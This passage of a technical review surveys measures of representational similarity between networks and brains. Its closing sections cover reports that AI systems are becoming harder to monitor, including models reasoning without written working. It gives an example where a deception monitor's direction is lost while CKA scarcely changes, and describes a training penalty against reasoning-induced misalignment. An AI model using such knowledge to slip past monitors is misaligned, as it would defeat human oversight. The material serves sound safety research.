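Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap did best in vision, although researchers seldom use it. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure according to the kind of data or, preferably, its results on the test that resembles the question at hand.

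How the data is prepared can also change the result. The table's Procrustes scores come from layers scaled to the same overall size. Without that scaling, the score for random labels in BERT rises from 0.49 to 0.86, which suggests that memorising random labels changed the size of the activity more than its arrangement.

*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) repeated many of the tests with a new measure. It works like CKA but keeps only each input's similarities to its nearest neighbours, and makes them add up to the same total for every input. The new measure had the best average rank in vision, tied with other neighbour-based measures on graphs, and did worse than CKA in language. So the split between kinds of data doesn't depend on one neighbour score.

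Islam and colleagues also used artificial shapes with a known answer. In one test, 500 points lie on five concentric rings, which merge one after another until a single ring remains. Similarity to the original should fall at each step. The new measure reproduced this order, but CKA with a wide RBF kernel, which behaves much like linear CKA, did not. Another test compares points on a curled-up sheet with points on an S-shaped one. They count the two shapes as the same because either sheet can bend into the other without tearing. CKA gives the pair a low score, which someone who cares about distances would prefer, so a known answer of this kind tests a measure against only one definition of similarity.

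The groups in *ReSi* have a milder form of the same problem. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the models behaved as intended, but they can't fully control what a model learns. Two models from the same group may solve the task differently, and a measure that correctly rates them as less similar will score lower on the benchmark.

### Recovering the true architecture

Neuroscientists often go further and infer that the brain is built like the model that scores highest. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this inference by replacing the brain with a target network whose design they knew. They compared it with six image networks, including convolutional networks, a Transformer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections (loops that feed activity back). One of the six always had the same architecture as the target, but its training usually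 started from different random weights. The conditions were much better than in a real experiment, with no measurement noise, 3,000 recorded units per layer and 3,200 images.

With linear regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most target layers. But for some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored higher than ResNet18 itself. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might have taken it as evidence of recurrence. With CKA, the correct architecture scored highest for every target tested, though some wrong candidates came close. The margins grew when the researchers included all the units instead of a sample.

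The measures also identified the architecture less reliably from pictures of textures and noise, which neuroscientists use to study early visual areas, than from photographs or rendered objects, even for early layers. But there were only 135 texture images and at least 3,000 of every other kind, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

No candidate will have exactly the brain's architecture, so Han and colleagues left the target's own architecture out of the candidates and tested only whether the measures could tell if the target was convolutional or a Transformer. They used 12 convolutional networks and 14 Transformers as candidates for three targets. CKA showed no significant difference between the two classes at 15 target layers, and regression showed none at 10. Regression therefore separated the classes at more layers, although CKA was better at finding an exact match.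 With either measure, a researcher who tried only a few candidates could easily have picked the wrong class.

They also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. If two copies of the same design score no higher than that, better regression scores are weak evidence about the brain's design. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the most predictive models did not match key properties of the neural circuit.

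### Rankings of brain models

Ansh Soni and colleagues reported in 2024 that the choice of measure strongly affects conclusions about which networks match the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that rankings are inconsistent.

Studies also report conflicting trends. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, models with higher accuracy on ImageNet tend to score higher on Brain-Score, a public benchmark of likeness to primate vision, though the trend levels off. In contrast, one study using RSA found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well. These studies used different data as well as different measures, so the choice of measure may not explain the conflict.

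Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, measured how much the tests within Brain-Score disagree. These tests cover several visual areas and many kinds of behaviour, such as whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. Across 80 models and 69 tests, the average correlation between two tests was only 0.198, and some pairs correlated negatively. Different formulas can't account for all of the disagreement, because the tests also use different brain areas, images and tasks. If the tests are sound, likeness to human vision has many separate aspects, and a model can be strong on one and weak on another.

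Höfling and colleagues used two measures, RSA and linear prediction, to compare 47 image and video models with the same brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models came first on both measures. But for most brain areas, several very different models scored within the margin of error of the best one, including models trained to match pictures with captions and a model trained to reconstruct 3D scenes.

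Linear prediction and RSA gave opposite verdicts on the best models, even though the models, people and videos were the same. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes that a model should resemble a brain as closely as one individual's brain resembles another's. On linear prediction, the best models reached or passed this level in almost every brain area, but on RSA they didn't. The verdict also depends on whose scans set the standard. One person's scans are noisy, so they predict another person's poorly. Averaging the scans of the other nine people sets a much higher standard.

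To separate the tied models, Höfling and colleagues looked at how well each brain area matches all the others. For example, activity in the first visual area, V1, should match V1 in another person well and higher areas less well. This pattern was very consistent between people. In several areas, it also resembled the physical wiring between areas, which they took from scans of 1,065 people. A model of V1 should show the same pattern. One that predicts V1 and the higher areas equally well may be useful for prediction, but it probably doesn't work like V1.

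None of the 47 models reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA models, which had the highest scores, did poorly on this test in most brain areas. In most areas, few models had both a high score and the right pattern. The test uses an ordinary similarity measure, mostly RSA, but is a much stricter check than a single score.

### Combining several measures

Measures that capture different things can be combined, most simply by averaging their scores, as Brain-Score does with its neural and behavioural tests. But the behavioural scores vary more between models, and Ahlert and colleagues found that they explained 95% of the variance in the overall score, compared with 33% for the neural scores. The two best models overall ranked 71st and 75th on the neural tests. Averaging ranks instead of scores gave an order that correlated at 0.47 with the official one. A correlation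 that low would change many conclusions about which models are most like a brain, although Ahlert and colleagues say the changes are arguably not dramatic.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity network fusion, a method from biology, to combine measures. Each measure produces a network of links between models, with stronger links for more similar pairs. The method then repeatedly updates each measure's network, using each model's five closest neighbours in that network and the average of the other measures' networks. Links that several measures support remain, while weak links that only one measure supports tend to fade. Finally, the method averages the networks.

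One test used 35 vision models, all trained on the same images, to check how well each measure separated model families with different architectures or training methods.

| Measure | d′ between model families |
|---|---|
| Fused network | 12.42 |
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

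The fused network also grouped together all the self-supervised models (those trained without labels), whatever their architecture. On brain scans, it separated visual areas with a d′ of 21.45, almost five times that of the best single measure.

These gains are probably smaller than they look. The repeated updates strengthen links within clusters and weaken links between them, so they would raise d′ even if the measures added little to one another. Running the same updates on near-copies of one measure would show how much of the gain comes from combining different ones. Wu and colleagues warn that the values aren't directly comparable across measures, and that fusion can't replace the individual measures because it hides which property makes two systems similar.

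The ranking of the single measures again depends on the test. Procrustes matched behaviour best in Bo and colleagues' experiments but came fourth among single measures here. This may be partly because the two studies compute it differently, one from the distance and the other from the correlation between matched units. Results also differ between tests based on brain anatomy. In Wu and colleagues' data, RSA and CKA recovered the order of visual areas best among single measures. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues also used anatomy as their standard, but found that the best measures were first-order ones, which compare activity directly instead of comparing tables of distances.

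### Coarse and fine distinctions

CKA does well in tests that require it to match behaviour or separate families of vision models, but badly in tests that delete components. Cloos and colleagues could also raise its score close to the maximum without making the task variable as easy to decode as it is in the real recording. Differences in how much of the variance each test changes can explain these results.

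Suppose a trained layer has ten large components, each with 9% of the variance, and a hundred small ones, each with 0.1%. We can compare it with three other layers, ignoring chance similarity.

| Compared with the trained layer | Linear CKA | NBS | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untrained network that shares nothing with it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A network with another seed that shares only the ten large components | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
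| The same layer, with noise in place of one small component | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Training changes the large components, so CKA separates the trained networks from the untrained one almost perfectly. CCA gives the two trained networks a score of only 0.09, because they differ in 100 of their 110 components. This is one reason CCA separates groups of models poorly.

Suppose the small component in the last row carried the one variable that a task needs. Removing it would make the task impossible, but CKA falls by only 0.00001. NBS and CCA fall by more, but all three drops are far smaller than the difference between two seeds. None of the measures would detect the removal by the threshold that Ding and colleagues used. The accuracy of a probe for the variable would drop to chance.

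Every measure may have failed on the antonym and arithmetic sentences for the same reason. Models from different seeds differ in many small ways, and perhaps only a few of these affect how a model handles antonyms. A score that adds up all the differences would mostly reflect the irrelevant ones.

So if a measure can separate trained from untrained networks, that is no evidence that it can detect the loss of one ability. Testing it on models with a known, narrow difference would be more informative. Ding and colleagues suggest a similar test for interpretability tools in general, using models with a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes them misclassify certain inputs. They call this a counter-audit because it checks the tool rather than the model.

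### A summary derived from the question

Researchers can start from a question and work out which geometric properties answer it, instead of choosing a general measure and then testing it. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) asked how well a linear readout will do on new inputs after learning from a limited number of examples. They considered many tasks that depend on the same latent variables, underlying properties of a situation such as an object's shape or size. *Nature Neuroscience* published the theory in 2026.

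A formula has been derived in which performance across the tasks depends on four properties of the activity. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026), written for Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes these properties.

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Neural–latent correlation | How closely the activity follows the latent variables |
| Neural dimension | How many independent directions the activity covers |
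| Signal–signal factorization | How far different variables, such as shape and size, have directions of their own |
| Signal–noise factorization | How well the directions of the variables avoid those of the noise |

The best geometry depends on how much data the readout has. The best codes compress the less informative variables when examples are scarce and expand them when examples are plentiful.

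A small invented example shows why compression can help. Suppose a layer has one direction for shape and another for size, and each variable has two equally common values. We train a simple readout to classify shape by giving each direction a weight equal to the average product of its activity and the correct answer. With four training examples, large objects may happen to be mostly round, and the readout will then rely partly on size. If size has four times the variance of shape, the readout gets 31% of new inputs wrong on average. Compressing size until the two variances are equal reduces the error to about 3%. With 100 examples, such coincidences are weak, and the error is below 1% even without compression. Compression can also hurt performance on a later task that depends on size, because noise can then drown out the size signal.

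The researchers tested the theory in two kinds of artificial networks and in recordings from rats and monkeys, and John reports that it predicted generalization in each case. The rats' brain activity also became less compressed during learning, as the theory predicts.

This theory is easier to test than a similarity measure because it predicts the readout's error, which can be measured. If the formula predicts an error of 10% and the measured error is 30%, the theory has failed, whereas a CKA of 0.8 can't be checked in this way. The theory's assumptions about the readout are also explicit, unlike those of CKA and CCA. However, it covers only the tasks and the linear readout that it assumes, and the researcher has to know the latent variables.

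The four properties can also trade off against each other. For example, a code with more dimensions may follow the latent variables less closely, so two systems can generalize equally well despite having very different geometry. That difference matters for judging whether the two systems work in the same way, but not for predicting whether a readout will generalize.

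## When two networks match in geometry but compute differently

Two networks can arrange the same inputs in the same way but organise their units very differently. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance depend only on the arrangement, so even a well-calibrated score on representative inputs would miss the difference. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such networks in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*.

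### Digit classifiers with specialised units

The researchers trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, using 20 random seeds. They also trained 20 networks with an extra objective for the last hidden layer, which has 800 units. This objective labels each unit with the digit that activates it most, then makes the responses of units with the same label more alike and those of units with different labels less alike. Many units in the ordinary networks respond to several digits to varying degrees, whereas units in the networks with the extra objective specialise in one. Accuracy was 98.6% without the objective and 98.3% with it.

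| Similarity to the ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes score | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of the units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The measure in the last row treats units as points instead of inputs. Each unit's position depends on its responses to all the inputs, so two units are close together if they respond alike. Bertram and colleagues then compare the two clouds of units using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance:

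GW = √( min over π of Σ |C(i, i′) − D(j, j′)|² π(i, j) π(i′, j′) )

C and D hold the distances between units in the two networks, and π(i, j) is the weight given to pairing unit i of one network with unit j of the other. The best pairing is the one that best preserves these distances. A unit can be split between several partners, so the networks can differ in size. The distance between the networks is the mismatch that remains under the best pairing. The similarity score is 1 minus the ratio of that distance to the distance to a cloud whose points all coincide.

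The specialised networks also differed in their attributions, which estimate how much each unit contributes to the output for each digit. The contributions were concentrated in fewer units and overlapped less between digits (0.41 compared with 0.46). On strongly blurred images, average accuracy fell from 31.8% to 28.2%.

The evidence for this change in behaviour is weak. The difference was significant only when averaged over the three strongest levels of blur, not at any one of them. The extra objective also changed how sharply the units were tuned and how they were connected, so the grouping of units may not be the cause. When the objective was five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94, so the usual measures respond to a large enough change.

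Recordings from mouse visual cortex gave a similar result. Bertram and colleagues selected about 100 neurons that covered the full range of response types, and another 100 from ten tight groups of similar neurons. Both samples matched the full population about equally well (RSA of 0.91 and 0.93, CKA of 0.92 and 0.93). But in an artificial network trained to predict neural activity, RSA was 0.88 for the varied sample and 0.75 for the grouped one, so similarity scores can sometimes distinguish the two kinds of sample.

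### What a rotation changes

Networks A and B from the first section help show when the organisation of units matters. B is a rotated copy of A, so their Gram matrices are identical and their CKA score is perfect. But A's two units are uncorrelated, while B's have a correlation of 0.79.

This difference doesn't affect what a linear readout can compute, because every weighted sum of A's units equals some weighted sum of B's. The digit classifiers also compute their answers from a linear readout of their 800 units, so if the ordinary and specialised networks had exactly the same geometry on blurred images, a linear readout could classify those images equally well in both. Any real drop in accuracy must therefore come from a difference in geometry on blurred images or from different readout weights. The similarity scores used only clean images, so computing CKA on blurred ones might have revealed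 the problem without a new measure.

How activity is divided among units matters when something acts on the units one at a time. Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so rotating the activity before this step changes what comes after it. Damage to individual units can also have different effects in the two networks. Silencing unit 1 of network A removes the difference between animals and vehicles, while silencing either unit of network B leaves it intact, because both of B's units are positive for animals and negative for vehicles. Anyone who wants to remove units or monitor a particular one therefore needs a measure that is sensitive to rotation, though this isn't necessary for someone who only wants to know what a linear readout can extract.

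One such measure is the soft-matching distance, which Khosla and Williams (2023) introduced in *Soft Matching Distance*. It pairs units by their responses and is unaffected by their order:

soft-matching distance = √( min over P of Σ P(i, j) ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

Here xᵢ is the responses of unit i in one network to all the inputs, yⱼ is the same for unit j in the other network, and P(i, j) is the weight of their pairing. Within each network, all units have equal total weight. If the networks are the same size, the best solution pairs the units one to one. Otherwise, units can divide their weight between several partners. A correlation-based version of the score gives 0.58 for networks A and B, which CKA rates as identical.

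Pairing each unit with its best-correlated partner, as Li and colleagues did, can make a wide network look similar to many others. Suppose networks X and Y have unrelated units, and network Z contains copies of both sets. That method gives a perfect score for X with Z and for Y with Z, but zero for X with Y. Soft matching gives 0.5 for X with Z, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in X.

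Khosla and Williams found that units' responses match across networks more than chance would predict, even in deep layers, and that the same is true in brains, so individual units aren't an arbitrary set of axes. Soft matching requires paired units to respond alike to the same inputs. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares only the distances within each network, so it could match ten groups of units specialised for ten digits with ten groups specialised for ten animals. Bertram and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested the Gromov–Wasserstein distance against known differences between circuits.

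### One function, many geometries

Two networks can also compute exactly the same function with different geometries. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this in two-layer linear networks. These multiply the input by a table of weights W₁ to get the hidden layer, and multiply the hidden layer by W₂ to get the output. As in Raghu and colleagues' argument for CCA, W₂ can undo any invertible linear map Q of the hidden layer:

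W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

The geometry can change a lot, because Q may stretch some directions far more than others. The hidden layer can also contain information irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels it out. For example, Braun and colleagues found weights that perfectly solved a task of placing items in a hierarchy while arranging those items in the shape of an elephant in the hidden layer.

They divide the solutions into four types, all with the lowest possible training error.

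| Type of solution | What else it minimises | Does the training data fix the Gram matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the combined map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation norm | The size of the hidden activity and of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | The size of W₁ and of W₂ | Yes |

Minimising the sum of squared weights fixes the hidden layer's geometry, as a small example shows. Suppose the output must be four times the input in one direction and equal to it in another. In the first direction, the two layers' weights must multiply to 4. Weights of 4 and 1 give a sum of squares of 17, while 2 and 2 give the minimum, 8. In the second direction, the best weights are 1 and 1. If the input varies equally in both directions, the hidden layer will have four times as much variance in the first as in the second. The hidden layer can then change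 only by rotation, which doesn't affect the Gram matrix.

Braun and colleagues then randomly changed the weights while keeping each network's output on the training data the same. RSA scores between least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The scores stayed constant for the two minimum-norm types. Comparisons between these two types gave an imperfect score even when both networks computed the same function, because each type has its own Gram matrix. RSA is therefore a reliable guide to whether networks compute the same function only when they are under the same constraint.

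Linear prediction also depended more on the type of solution than on the function. Networks that kept irrelevant information about the input could predict networks that had discarded it, but prediction in the other direction was poor.

Robustness to noise in the weights fixes the geometry of the hidden layer. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not, because both depend only on the combined map W₂W₁. The hidden activity multiplies any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so noise in the weights does the least damage when the hidden activity and W₂ are both small. The minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise exactly these two quantities. Penalising large weights has a similar effect, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that weight decay made separate training runs agree.

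Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They showed that a broad class of weight changes that preserve the network's function affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by undoing these changes. The layer's uncentred Gram matrix is a sum with one term for each unit, so copying a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies doubles that unit's contribution to the matrix without changing the output. Adding a unit with outgoing weights of zero also contributes to the matrix without changing the output.

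They trained networks with two hidden units on XOR and found two families of solutions whose Gram matrices were nearly uncorrelated. They could make a network from one family resemble the other by adding units that had no effect on the output. Irrelevant units raise the similarity score here, although the section on variance showed that an irrelevant component can also lower it.

These results describe possible networks, which may differ from the ones that training usually produces. Gradient descent from small starting weights seems to favour solutions with small weights, and weight decay would tend to shrink units that do nothing. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights makes the geometry unique in nonlinear networks too. Knowing how a network was trained therefore helps us judge how much its geometry reveals about its function.

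### Same shape, different dynamics

Measures such as CKA can also miss how the points in a representation connect. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) proposes comparing the intrinsic geometry of representations, which depends on distances measured along the surface that the activity forms. For example, a closed ring and a ring with a tiny gap have almost the same straight-line distances between points, but in the ring with the gap, the path along the ring from one side of the gap to the other goes all the way round.

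In recurrent networks, how one state leads to the next is central to the computation. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives occasional pulses of 1 or −1 on three channels and must remember the latest pulse on each. The networks typically solved this with eight stable states, one for each combination of remembered pulses, and unstable states that route activity between them.

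The networks all solved the task, but SVCCA grouped them by architecture and activation function. The pattern of stable and unstable states and the routes between them was much more similar across architectures. The comparison of these states excluded networks with an unusual number of them (fewer than 10%), which may make the networks look slightly more uniform than they are. On another task, some untrained networks were more similar to trained networks with the same activation function than two groups of trained networks with different activation functions were to each other.

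Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, developed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare how networks' states change over time:

1. Combine each state with a series of earlier states, so that the data include recent history.
2. For each network, fit a table A that predicts the next combined state from the current one by a linear map.
3. Find the rotation C that makes the two tables match as closely as possible, and report the remaining difference:

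DSA distance = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

For 240 networks trained on the same memory task, a classifier could identify a network's architecture from the Procrustes distances, but it did little better than chance with the DSA distances, which were close to zero.

They also tested the opposite case, where the shapes match but the dynamics differ. Three kinds of network accumulated noisy evidence for a decision. In the first, a small push grows until the network settles into one of two states. In the second, the effect of a push persists, and in the third it fades. The researchers chose the inputs so that all three followed the same average path. Procrustes distance could not tell them apart, but DSA could, partly because it used individual noisy trials while Procrustes used only averages. The noise acts as a series of small pushes, which reveal how each network responds.

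DSA has problems of its own. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, define two systems as having the same dynamics if some one-to-one relabelling h of the states turns one into the other:

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

Here f and g are the rules that take each system to its next state. Taking a step and then relabelling must give the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. DSA allows any rotation of the fitted tables. Some rotations don't correspond to any relabelling, and some relabellings aren't rotations, so a small DSA distance doesn't prove that the dynamics are the same, and a large one doesn't prove that they differ.

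They tested this with the logistic map, a simple rule that takes x to kx(1 − x) and can settle down or behave chaotically depending on k. After they relabelled the states with a smooth function, DSA no longer identified the underlying systems as the same, but their own measure, which is limited to real relabellings, did. However, they gave it a set of candidate relabellings that included the correct one, and nobody would know such a set in advance for a brain or a large network.

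External inputs also complicate the comparison, because they can drive two systems along similar paths even if the systems' own dynamics differ. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version of DSA that separates the effects of the inputs from those of the systems' own dynamics.

### What similarity can guarantee

These counterexamples don't mean that geometry reveals nothing about function. Almudévar and Ortega show when similarity does carry over, using the idea of **usable information**. This is the amount by which a representation improves predictions of a target, given a limited set of allowed predictors:

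usable information = best loss without the representation − best loss with it

If only linear predictors are allowed, a feature that is present but can't be read out linearly adds nothing. The homomorphic encryption example in the section on simple and complex features is an extreme case.

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task once the other is available. They call them representationally similar if this holds when the task is to reconstruct the input. The input determines the correct answer to any fixed classification task, so representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every such task, provided the allowed predictors can be combined. The reverse is not true, because two networks can keep the same information about a task but discard different irrelevant details.

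Their experiments on image-recognition models are consistent with this. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that one network's activity could almost fully replace the other's also approached 1. Replacement often worked even when representational similarity was low. In another test, networks were at least as similar on 20 broad categories as on the 100 narrower ones within them, with rare exceptions that Almudévar and Ortega attribute to training noise.

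The guarantee requires a perfect match, because the score can be high even when a property is lost, as happened when the size unit of network A was silent. It covers only the inputs on which the networks match, so a match on clean digits doesn't extend to blurred ones. It also covers only the information available in a layer, which two networks could have computed in different ways.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, connect similarity to mechanism more directly. A mechanistic interpretation describes the steps by which a model performs a task. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this without writing down the interpretations, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check how often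 each model is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model:

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

Here p₁ and p₂ are these frequencies for the two models. If the models work the same way, each frequency should be about one half, which gives a congruity of 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, the congruity is 0.

In their first test, the researchers wrote six algorithms to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms used sorting and two used counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. This is good evidence that similarity scores can help identify algorithms, because the researchers knew how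 each network worked.

They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit (a set of connected components) for this task and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But the families differ in their training data and architecture, which might explain part of the gap. To use the method, researchers must also know which components matter for the task, so they still have to find the circuit.

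Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far apart two interpretations can be. In simplified form, with d for the linear mismatch between the models' representations, these are

distance between interpretations ≤ d + spread₁ + spread₂ + errors

distance between interpretations ≥ (d − errors) / (1 + L)

Each spread is how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be, and L is how strongly a small change in the circuit can affect the representation. The errors include several approximations and the differences between the models' outputs, and they differ between the two formulas. If d is 0.1, both spreads are 0.05 and the errors are zero, the interpretations can be at most 0.2 apart. If both spreads are 0.5 instead, the limit rises to 1.1, so the same small mismatch guarantees much less. A vague interpretation, such as "the model finds the right name", has a large spread because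 very different networks fit it.

The proofs assume that one linear map can approximately predict the model's output from each layer's activity, and another can approximately predict the activity from the output. This is a strong assumption, because real layers contain much information that never reaches the output. If it held closely, any two models with nearly the same outputs would have nearly linearly related layers, whatever algorithms they used. If it holds only loosely, the errors are large and the limits are weak. The results support using similarity to test for a shared mechanism, but they don't provide a CKA score above which two models must work in the same way.

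### Ablation, patching and stitching

An intervention can test whether a network uses some part of its activity by changing that part and measuring the effect on the output. The behavioural tests in the previous section, by contrast, compared similarity scores with what networks do.

**Ablation** silences a unit or direction, or replaces its activity with an average value. Removing all the units that Theiss and colleagues added wouldn't change the output, so ablation would expose them. But ablating one unit at a time can be misleading. If two units have identical activity and outgoing weights of 5 and −5, their contributions cancel, but silencing either one changes the output a lot. If a network has two copies of a useful unit, silencing one removes only half of their combined effect, which makes the feature look less important than it is. Network B has two overlapping units, and silencing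 either one leaves the animal–vehicle distinction intact, so someone who tested them separately might conclude that neither was needed for it.

**Activation patching** replaces part of the activity for one input with the matching part for another. If the output changes to fit the second input, the replaced part carried information that the network uses. In network A, replacing the cat's activity in unit 2 with the dog's makes the cat's representation identical to the dog's. The same replacement in network B gives (1, 1.8), which doesn't match any of the four inputs. The later layers may respond to this unfamiliar activity in ways they never normally do. Patching along the size direction instead of a single unit would avoid the problem, but the researcher has to find that direction first.

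A successful patch also doesn't rule out other explanations. Sun and Toneva cite work showing that several circuits and several high-level algorithms can fit the same network. If researchers can use arbitrarily complicated maps between an algorithm's steps and the network's activity, they can make almost any algorithm fit. Restricting the maps, such as to linear ones, makes a successful test more informative.

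**Model stitching** connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, called a stitcher. If the combined network performs well, the first network's activity contains what the second network's later layers need for the task. Almudévar and Ortega show that the increase in loss after stitching measures the usable information about the task that the first network lacks. A low CKA score doesn't show that such information is missing, since it may reflect only a harmless stretch of the activity or features irrelevant to the task.

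Stitching has to work in both directions to show functional similarity. A network that recognises 100 species may retain all the information needed to recognise 20 broader groups, while a network that recognises only the groups may have discarded details needed to tell the species apart. Almudévar and Ortega therefore divide the accuracy after stitching by the original accuracy in each direction and report the lower ratio. In their experiments, the two directions often gave quite different results.

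A powerful stitcher may do part of the computation itself, so a good result could reflect what the stitcher learned. A weak or poorly trained stitcher may fail even when the representation contains the necessary information. Even a simple stitcher can connect networks that rely on different features. The networks that recognised images from a single added pixel could probably be stitched to an ordinary network on images with that pixel, because the pixel reveals the class. The stitched network would fail on images without the pixel, so the choice of inputs matters as much for interventions as for similarity scores.

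## What alignment decisions ask of a geometric summary

Safety researchers use CKA, principal components and probes to choose which layers to protect during training, to judge whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge, and to trace a copied model to its source. A crude summary is good enough for some of these decisions because a later test will expose a mistake. The choice of measure matters much more when there is no such test.

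Internal evidence is becoming more important partly because outward evidence is getting harder to use. Developers often monitor an AI agent by having another model review its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than expected.

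One of these properties is that models write out their working on hard problems. According to AISI figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent.

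### One lost direction

Suppose a developer updates a model and compares one layer before and after. The old layer has forty independent directions, twenty with a variance of 4 and twenty with a variance of 1. The update replaces one of the variance-1 directions with noise, and a deception monitor that reads only that direction stops working. The variance formulas from earlier still give a CKA of 339/340, or about 0.997, and an NBS of 99/100, or 0.990. The angular Procrustes score, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match, is 0.91.

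Investigating every update that scores below 0.95 on angular Procrustes could flag harmless ones. The developer might choose this rule because 0.91 looks more worrying than 0.997, but an update that doubles the activity along one of the large directions without destroying anything can score even lower than 0.91.

| Comparison of the old and new layers | One small direction lost | One large direction doubled, nothing lost |
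|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.997 | 0.87 |
| NBS | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Angular Procrustes score | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Regression, predicting the old layer from the new | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same, for the worst-predicted direction | 0 | 1.00 |

All three similarity measures rate the harmless update as the larger change, so no cut-off on any of them could accept it and reject the other update. Regression gets the order right, but only by 0.01, which sampling error could easily hide. The loss becomes obvious only when the developer predicts each old direction separately.

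The evidence so far is mixed on whether the directions that matter for safety account for little of the variance. The components that describe a model's character can account for a fifth of the variance or more, while the word directions that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude had little variance but a large effect on its answers.

How much CKA falls when a direction is lost also depends on the prompts. Suppose one of the large directions separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and has a variance of 4 on a set where half the requests are harmful. On a set where only one request in a hundred is harmful, its variance is about 0.16. Losing the direction would lower CKA to 0.95 on the first set but only to 0.9999 on the second. On a set where every request is harmful, the direction would have no variance, and losing it would not change CKA.

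### Choosing layers for a safety penalty

Training a model on harmless reasoning problems can make it more willing to carry out harmful requests. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to prevent this. The method first finds a safety direction in each layer, which is the average difference between the model's activity when it refuses a harmful request and when it complies. It then adds a penalty during training for moving the activity along this direction, and uses CKA to choose which layers get the penalty.

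For each layer, they compared the original model with the version trained on reasoning, once on 300 harmful prompts and once on 300 harmless ones:

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that training changed the layer more on harmful prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the chosen layers were 15 to 19, where the ratio was between 1.25 and 1.50. In the 3-billion-parameter version, they were layers 20 to 26, where the ratio reached 2.27.

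| Share of harmful requests fulfilled | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| After reasoning training | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| With the penalty on the first choice of layers | 18.7% | 11.3% |
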